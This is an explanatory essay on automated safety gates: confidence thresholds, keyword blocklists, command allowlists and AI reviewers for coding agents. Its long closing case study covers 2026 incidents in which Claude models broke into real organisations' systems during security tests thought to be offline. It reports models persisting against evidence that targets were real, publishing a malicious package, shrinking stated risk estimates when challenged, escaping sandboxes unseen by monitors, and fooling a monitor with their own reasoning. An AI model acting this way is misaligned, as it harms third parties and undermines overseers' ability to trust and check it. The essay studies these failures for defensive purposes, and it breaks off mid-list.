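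In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, face recognition software that Amazon was marketing to police. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the ACLU searched for every member of Congress in a database of 25,000 arrest photos, for $12.33, using Amazon's default match threshold of 80%. Nearly 40% of the 28 members falsely matched were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. That is only 11 people, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

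An error rate that seems negligible for one pair of photographs becomes serious when the police search a large database. With 535 members, the test involved over 13 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members had one false match, the software erred in about one comparison in half a million, yet it linked one member in 19 to a stranger's arrest. At the same rate, a single search of ten million photos would return about 20 false matches.

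Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. A spokeswoman told Connecticut Public (2018) that an 80% threshold was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but not for identifying people. The company recommended 95% in its statement to Courthouse News, and soon afterwards gave 99% as the figure for police work. The ACLU replied that Amazon's own website showed 80% for "Face-Based User Verification". A lower threshold may be defensible for verification, which is easier because it compares a face with one claimed identity instead of thousands of strangers. But Amazon had chosen 80% as the default, so a police officer who kept it would have been using a threshold the company considered unacceptable for identifying people. Neither side attributed the choice of default to a deadline.

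A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, as Amazon said, but it does not make a match into an identification. A later case from Florida illustrates this. Police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, after face recognition software returned a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The Jacksonville sheriff's office uses a system with algorithms from a different company, Idemia, and each vendor has its own scale, so its 93% can't be compared with Amazon's 95% or 99%.

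The police had better evidence than the score. Dillon lived five hours from the restaurant where the suspect was a regular, and had told officers he had never been to the city. A search of licence plate cameras did not find his car nearby. The police left these facts out of the warrant application, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, which describes the suit Dillon filed in June 2026. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs the system and is also a defendant, replied that face recognition alone can never provide probable cause for an arrest, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. By the office's account, the arresting department treated the match as proof, although the office had supplied it as a hint.

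The police in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar policy of treating face recognition matches only as leads, according to a complaint by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling does not settle whether the detective relied on the match alone.

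Other cases have been worse for the people involved. Angela Lipps, a grandmother whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in 2025, spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen in June.

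These counts can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches led police to the right person, and some wrongful arrests never reach a court or a newspaper. The accounts also don't attribute the arrests to deadlines, so any role for haste is an inference. They do show that officers made arrests even though evidence they already had, or could easily have obtained, contradicted the match.

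They also suggest what kind of corroboration would be useful. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* points out that because the software finds similar faces, an innocent person it picks out usually looks like the suspect. An officer who compares the photos, or a witness who picks the same face from a line-up, may be repeating the software's mistake. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as the location of a car or a phone, is a much better check.

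### When a confidence gate is worth having

Without a confidence gate, there would often be no human review at all, because nobody can pay people to read everything. In the invented example, reviewers see the 2,000 messages out of 10,000 that the system is most likely to get wrong. Even badly calibrated scores can direct attention well, as the geometry conjectures show. The scores can also be improved. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) uses a simple separate model to estimate an agent's chance of success from the record of its whole run, and reports better calibration and ranking than earlier methods on eight benchmarks.

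A team can rely on a confidence threshold only after testing it on the population it will serve. To do this, the team has people label real cases the model has scored, then counts false passes and false blocks separately for each group that might differ. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates the model and its review process together, weighing reliability against the amount of oversight and its cost. The team needs to repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the users change.

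As with self-reported labels, it is safer to act on a score that stops a case than on one that lets it through. However, reviewers will then spend time on groundless doubts, which may be common. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence estimate fell from 58% to 17% as it worked through the coding tasks. The drop was about as large on the tasks the model solved as on those it failed.

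The rarer the errors must be, the more labelled cases a team needs to test. If a gate wrongly accepts 1% of cases, the chance of finding no error in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 labelled cases without an error are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1% in the group they came from. To support a rate below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 cases without an error. Few teams can label that many, and where a single false pass could be disastrous, they will do better to limit what an accepted case can do.

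## Keyword filters and command lists

A keyword filter is one of the easiest safety gates to build. It needs only a list of words and a program that looks for them, whereas a confidence threshold needs a model to produce the score. An engineer can write a keyword filter in an afternoon and run it over millions of documents.

A text match shows only that a string of characters is present, not what it means, why somebody wrote it or what will happen as a result. The word "kill" appears in threats, crime novels and advice on closing a frozen program, and many threats don't contain it.

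### Precision and recall

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 messages, including 20 threats, and its operator flags every message that contains "kill". (The numbers are invented.)

| | Contains "kill" | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless messages | 38 | 942 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 12 of 50, or 24%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the filter flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The eight threats it misses are false passes. If the operator deletes flagged messages automatically, the 38 harmless ones are false blocks. Epic's first sepsis model had a precision of 12% and a recall of 33% at Michigan.

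Precision depends on how common the harm is. If only 2 of the 1,000 messages were threats, and "kill" appeared in the same share of threats and the same share of other messages as before, recall would stay at 60% but precision would fall to about 3%. Developers often test filters on collections with many harmful examples, where measured precision will be higher than it is on real traffic.

The operator could ask a moderator to read the 50 flagged messages instead of deleting them automatically. A careful moderator would delete no harmless messages and would read only a twentieth of all messages, but would never see the eight threats the filter missed. The recall of a two-stage gate is the first stage's recall multiplied by the share of flagged harmful cases that the second stage also catches, so it can't exceed the first stage's recall. The first stage therefore needs high recall, but its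 precision can be low if the reviewers can handle the load.

### The blocklist that cleaned C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of web text that Google used to train its T5 language model. Google built it from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among other steps, Google discarded every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", and nobody reviewed the result.

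The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A false block does little harm there, because the user can type the rest of the word. C4's creators used the same list to decide what a language model would learn from.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the corpus with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. These made up 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because they were on average more than three times as long as the others. A rule that removes a document for a single match will tend to remove long documents, whatever they are about.

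The researchers then sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The filter's precision may be higher than 31%, since its creators also wanted to remove hateful and otherwise offensive text, but many of the removed pages were plainly harmless.

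The blocklist also removed documents in some dialects much more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues used a model that estimates a document's dialect from its words. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The estimated dialect is itself a proxy and can't show who wrote a particular page, though errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. The difference is not visible in the overall removal rate of 8% because nearly all the documents were in White-aligned English.

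The gap exists partly because a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it. The list included a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and a text match can't take the speaker into account. The filter was also especially likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation. In a manual check of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", most were sexual or offensive, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not. Some of these were about same-sex marriage.

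The audit did not measure how much of the hateful text the filter caught, but hateful text often contains no listed word. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to build datasets from the web, and warn that models trained on such data will work badly on text by and about the people it leaves out. They do not mention a deadline as a reason for the filter. They could audit the filter because the list and the source pages were public. A private classifier would have been harder to check.

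### Filtering dangerous knowledge in two stages

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used keywords for a narrower purpose. They wanted to train language models that know little about the biology relevant to biological weapons, so that people who download a model can't easily bring out that knowledge. Their filter worked as follows:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 research papers on sensitive subjects. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of those papers than of general biology.
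2. A program searched every training document and escalated those with at least two of the terms. These were 8.42% of the documents for the main phase of training and 9.36% of those for a shorter final phase.
3. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the escalated documents. The pipeline discarded those above a threshold and kept the rest.

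In tests, the keyword stage had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, or 58% when the test left out ordinary web pages. More than a third of the test documents were on the target subject, so precision on the web would be much lower. Recall may also be lower on the web, because most of the target documents in the test were papers from the collection that had supplied the keywords, or rewritten versions of such papers. The filter might more often miss a page that explained the subject in everyday words.

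The classifier corrected many of the false alarms, cutting the share of documents discarded in the final phase of training from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier processed only escalated documents, so building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers trained models from scratch with different filters and gave them multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons, where guessing scores about 25%:

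| Filter | Weapons-related biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

Each filter removed more than 60% of the model's advantage over guessing. Adding the classifier made the result about half a point worse on the target and about two points better on general knowledge. Each row describes a single model, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

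The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) of related material, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The test questions were also a proxy for dangerous ability. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original benchmark, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone.

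This success may not extend to offensive language, which C4's filter was meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues cite other experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn from only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness.

### Commands judged by their text

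Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands on the user's computer. Both let users write rules that allow or refuse commands based on their text, often their first words, so that the agent doesn't have to ask about every command.

A command's text is a poor guide to what the command will do. The text names a program and some inputs, but the effect also depends on what the files contain, which account and machine the command runs on, and what is already there. A command that uploads code may look the same whether the code goes to the team's private repository, which is routine, or to a public one, which is a leak. A rule that allows any command starting with "python" allows every program that anyone could write in Python.

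Many users give such permission anyway. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule by June 2026; 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules among OpenAI's own staff and attributes them to frustration with constant interruptions. These sources document impatience but not deadline pressure.

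Asking a person to approve every command is also unreliable, because people stop reading the requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Real users may be more careful, since developers working on their own code have more to lose than testers in an artificial project, but the decline within a session suggests that repeated requests make people less careful.

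The main replacement is a second model that reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic now makes this the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Claude Code applies the user's rules first, then allows most file reading and editing inside the project without review and sends nearly everything else to the second model. In this mode, it suspends the broadest allow rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests.

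Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that is instructed to judge a command by its real-world impact instead of its surface wording. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, which could lead it to approve something dangerous. Claude Code also gives the reviewer facts that are missing from the command's text. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any.

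Like the biology filter, this reviewer has a cautious first stage and a more careful second one. In March 2026 Anthropic reported its errors on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed most of the false blocks but also let through some actions that the first had rightly stopped. With only 52 cases, the true share of misses could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Attribute substitution can therefore also occur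 in the reviewing model, when it treats a loosely related message as permission.

The reviewer did much better than people in the later experiment, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic made this comparison itself, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI's Codex depends more on a sandbox, and its reviewing model checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. In an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer refused 7 of the other 720. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this kind of system does not guarantee security, partly because the reviewer doesn't monitor what happens inside the sandbox. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, describes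 its own allowlist and reviewing model as "best-effort guardrails".

Command lists are still useful alongside these reviewers. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise rules for common safe commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, so that fewer requests need review. Anthropic recommends enforcing a firm prohibition with a rule that refuses the command, because the reviewer may lose track of an instruction the user gave earlier in a long conversation. Such a rule always applies, but only to the command as written. To prevent the effect itself, a team needs a limit (a "contract" in the terms used for tool annotations), such as a sandbox or a server that rejects unapproved changes.

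### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

A crude text filter was very useful when Anthropic needed to find out how often its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. The company ran two searches, and the first was quicker.

In July 2026 Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic says it used an AI agent for the search because of the number of transcripts and because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so time pressure is documented in this case.

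The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

The company then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

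The four incidents comprised seven test runs, so fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts recorded an incident of that severity. The first stage would have been unsuitable for making final decisions, because a web address is no evidence of a break-in. But it reduced the number of transcripts Claude had to read by a factor of 52. It probably also had high recall, because a model can hardly attack a system on the internet without an address for it, and the address will usually appear in the transcript. C4's blocklist was less closely connected to its target, since a page can be hateful without using any listed word.

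The wider search also relied less on prior beliefs about where the problem was. Anthropic had limited the July search to tests in which it thought internet access was possible, but that belief also needed checking.

The second stage could also have made mistakes. When Anthropic tested a separate set of monitors on the incidents, the monitors missed the most worrying one because they accepted the model's written claim that it was in a simulation. Claude's review found that incident, but a reviewer that reads a model's account of its own actions may be misled by it.

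### When a filter may decide

A filter that only sorts cases for review still determines which cases go unreviewed. After Anthropic's first stage, Claude did not review the other 472 million transcripts. A team can let a filter sort cases if it has good evidence of high recall. To get that evidence, the team has to look for harmful cases among those the filter did not flag.

A random sample is enough for common harms but reveals almost nothing about very rare ones. If the forum operator reads 475 of the 950 unflagged messages, about four of the eight missed threats should turn up. But even if a sample of 3,000 from the 472 million unflagged transcripts contained no incidents, the rest could still contain hundreds of thousands. For rare harms, testing the filter on known harmful cases is more useful. Anthropic in effect did this when its wider search found the four incidents again. Four cases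 are few, and all came from tests by the same outside partner, so a team should add varied cases of its own if it can.

Blocking a case on a text match alone is justified only if the match is precise enough on real traffic and the false blocks do little harm and don't fall mainly on one group. The keyword-only biology filter came fairly close to meeting these conditions. It discarded many harmless documents, but the model had hundreds of millions of others to learn from, and its general knowledge barely suffered. C4's filter discarded a similar share of documents but removed far more from some groups than from others. Nobody told members of those groups that a filter had removed their pages, so they didn't know to complain.

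Allowing a case because it contains no forbidden words is reasonable if nobody is trying to avoid those words and a few wrongly allowed cases would do little damage. Both conditions largely held for the biology filter, which kept over 90% of documents without further review. It isn't safe to assume either for a coding agent, because it may be following instructions that an attacker placed on a web page, and a single command may be enough to delete a company's data. A text match should be enough to allow an agent's command only if the rule is narrow and the user knows what the command will do in that project, or if a sandbox keeps the possible damage small.

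## A case in full: test environments described as offline

A description of a test environment can't show what the environment is connected to, just as a command's text can't show which machine the command will reach. In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that the company had believed were offline. It first explained the break-ins largely by what the models had written about their situation, then withdrew that explanation six weeks later. Anthropic had relied on a description it could have tested, both when it assumed the tests were offline and when it first explained the break-ins.

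### Seven runs that reached real systems

Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information, the flag. Anthropic runs such tests before a release to learn how much a model could help an attacker, so it switches off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic acknowledged that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

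On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found the three incidents that it made public on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also covers the one it found later. The seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each:

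| Model | Route to the internet | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Same route as the research model | A third party's machine | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Direct connection | A company with almost the same name as the fictional target | The company's system stopped responding, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
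| Internal research model | Through the machines it was supposed to attack | An unrelated company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Credentials it found in the exercise | PyPI, where it published a malicious package, and then a security company's database | The session timed out |

### What the builders relied on

In all four prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic believed this was true of Irregular's setup, but nobody had confirmed it. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and said neither had known about the open connection until July.

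This misunderstanding was easy to make because Irregular's tests are not always offline. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published by Irregular, explains that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet, and that settings differ between experiments. So someone had to choose the right setting for each test and tell the customer what it was. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said the company had not configured the isolation controls for these tests and that it had fixed the problem the day it came to light.

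A single attempt to reach an outside address from the model's own machine would probably have revealed internet access only in the Opus 4.7 environment. In the other three incidents, the model reached the internet through another machine or with credentials it found. A tester would have had to try every machine and credential in the exercise to find those routes. Anthropic conceded in July that carefully checking all the routes to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

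Ordinary test results gave almost no warning. Irregular says that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations led to an incident, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's July review found six such runs among 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. The connection could have been open through thousands of uneventful runs without the models using it.

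Once the connection was open, there were few other safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring hardening its own systems, at one point moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

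Irregular also relied on a weak check of the fictional company's name. It normally makes sure that an invented name doesn't match a real company or website, but this time it missed a little-known domain. Such a check also goes out of date as people register new domains. Irregular now says it needs to repeat the check before each run.

Other developers had accepted the same assurance. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Meta also disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests, and that Irregular confirmed all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue. Irregular had told the developers about it in late July. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company declined to answer when a reporter asked in August whether any other clients were affected.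 Google's disclosure came six weeks later. A developer reassured by its rivals' use of Irregular would have been treating one unverified assumption as several independent pieces of evidence.

Irregular reports that it typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more on several models. But neither company gives haste as the reason for the open connection, so the idea that the schedule contributed to it is an inference.

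### The July diagnosis

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. The distinction affects the remedy, because if a false prompt had misled well-behaved models, better test environments would solve most of the problem.

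Anthropic's main evidence was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out between actions, in which several models had regularly called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic concluded that these models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise.

This was attribute substitution on a question about causes. It is hard to find out what a model would have done if it had known the truth. Anthropic instead settled the question using the model's written reasoning about its situation, a self-report that was already in the transcript.

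The July post already contained reasons for doubt. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but continued. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the calendar year, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. Anthropic reported all this and said that how far Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour, but kept its overall interpretation.

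On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that reading. It wrote that it should not have drawn firm conclusions about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that wanting to disclose the incidents promptly had limited its early analysis. The company itself has therefore documented time pressure in this second substitution.

Anthropic had good reasons to hurry. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, and other developers needed to check their own tests. But Anthropic could have published the facts just as quickly and left the cause open.

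### Rerunning the transcripts with different evidence

The method that did most to test the models' account is resampling. It works as follows:

1. Researchers copy a transcript up to a chosen action.
2. They change one thing, for instance by adding a sign that the network is real.
3. They run the model from that point many times. Where they want to see several further steps, another model invents the computer's replies.
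4. A language model grades each continuation for whether Claude still takes the harmful action, and the researchers compare the rate with that of the unedited transcript.

If Claude attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less. The results differed by model:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | Stronger signs that the network was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in about 45% |
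| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish |
| Research model, at the point where it had stopped | None | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of continuations |
| Research model, same point | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | It never stopped |
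| Research model, same point | A sentence in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing an established business | It engaged with the real site in 67% of continuations, against 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

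Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real, but this made no clear difference to what it did next. Under the expected-cost rule for a safety gate, that is reckless even if the model was truly unsure whether the target was real. At one point it put the chance at 5%. At 5%, going ahead makes sense only if attacking a real third party is less than 19 times as bad as giving up on a harmless exercise, and it is surely much worse than that.

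When a researcher asked why it was continuing despite that 5%, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, although the question contained no new evidence about the target. When challenged in cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, it switched to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly. It showed fresh copies of the model each computer reply from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the replies came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only three replies, or 1%. The model was able to recognize replies from real systems, but its earlier commitments seem to have affected how it read new evidence, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

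Reminding Mythos 5 to stay within the exercise was also more effective when the reminder was recent. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

Resampling undermined another of the July conclusions. Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism" because its most recent model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. The 5.5% rate suggests that the model stopped by luck. If every stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the chances were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

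The method has several weaknesses. The edited evidence and invented replies can't fully reproduce the original environment. The model also continues from a transcript that already contains its own bad behaviour, which may make it more likely to keep behaving badly. The graders make mistakes, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates. Even a clean result shows what changes the model's behaviour, which is not quite the same as what the model believes. Signs that a network is real may also be poor evidence in an exercise designed to look real.

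Anthropic tried to examine the model's beliefs more directly, using tools that translate its internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool detected a signal that the environment was real. But that tool can produce false output, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. The evidence against the July reading is mainly behavioural.

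### A monitor that accepted the same story

When Anthropic tested its automated offline monitor on the incidents, the monitor made the same mistake as the July analysts. It accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and the computer's replies, the monitor flagged about 50%.

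Removing the reasoning would not work in every case. In the research model's incident, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning; the actions and replies alone did not trigger an alarm. A team could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and escalate a case if either run flags it, though this would cost more and raise more false alarms.

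Claude Code's reviewing model, which isn't given the agent's explanations, did better on one incident and worse on another. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the reviewer is instructed not to block ordinary exercises and that run looked like one.

### How much the false prompt explains

Another reading, close to Anthropic's own in July, is that the builders misled the models. The prompts contained a false statement about the network and set no limits on where to look for the flag. These exercises normally include realistic details, and in the Opus 4.7 runs the real company had nearly the same name as the target. A person in that position might also have mistaken a working website for part of the exercise.

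Irregular still leans this way, writing that models "believed they were in simulated environments". It doesn't think the name mix-up reveals anything notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. Constantin similarly argues that a model which acts aggressively in what it understands to be an exercise is doing what it was asked to do. Irregular built the environment, so it has an interest in this explanation, though it would have benefited more from one that blamed the models.

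Much of this reading still holds as an account of how the incidents began and how to prevent them. Anthropic still thinks they would not have happened in sealed environments, and in August it said the setup had contributed to the models' behaviour. Its experiments support this, since clear statements about what was real or permitted stopped most of the attacks. The research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. When Anthropic reran that moment and let the model end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working.

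The false prompt is a weaker explanation for why the models persisted. It doesn't explain Opus 4.7's behavior, because Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real and assumed it had permission. When researchers asked who had granted that permission, it always conceded that nobody had. The false prompt does explain why Mythos 5 first guessed that the internet was simulated, but not why it kept to that guess despite hours of contrary evidence.

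A separate test weakens the excuse further, because its builders did not mistakenly believe the network was sealed. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity evaluation. The model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real software project. Anthropic regards that behaviour as severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

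The false prompt and the models' conduct both caused the harm, and fixing either might have prevented most of it. The judgement of how much weight each deserves still comes mostly from Anthropic, which is assessing its own product, although the September revision is more credible because it went against the company's interest.

METR, the outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to further transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and allowed for extensions. No report seems to have appeared by early December 2026. METR has published two other pieces on Anthropic since the agreement, but they address different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's own risk report.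 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment, so outsiders may also be unable to check all the evidence behind METR's eventual conclusions about the incidents.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Anthropic's researchers still trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than their newer tools because they have more experience interpreting those. That trust may become harder to justify. In December 2026, AISI reported in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind that post, that some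 are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of those properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, finding no bad intention in its written reasoning is weaker evidence that it had none.

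Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, although they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied the same two abilities in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They call these abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

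Monitoring only a model's actions also has limits. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not what they wrote. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

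Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to conceal what it did in the incidents, and the model's reasoning was long and detailed. The analysts erred by assuming that an explanation that seemed sincere was also accurate. Their task would have been harder if the model had written less.

### New rules for test partners

At the end of August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and said that it was following them itself. The main ones are these:

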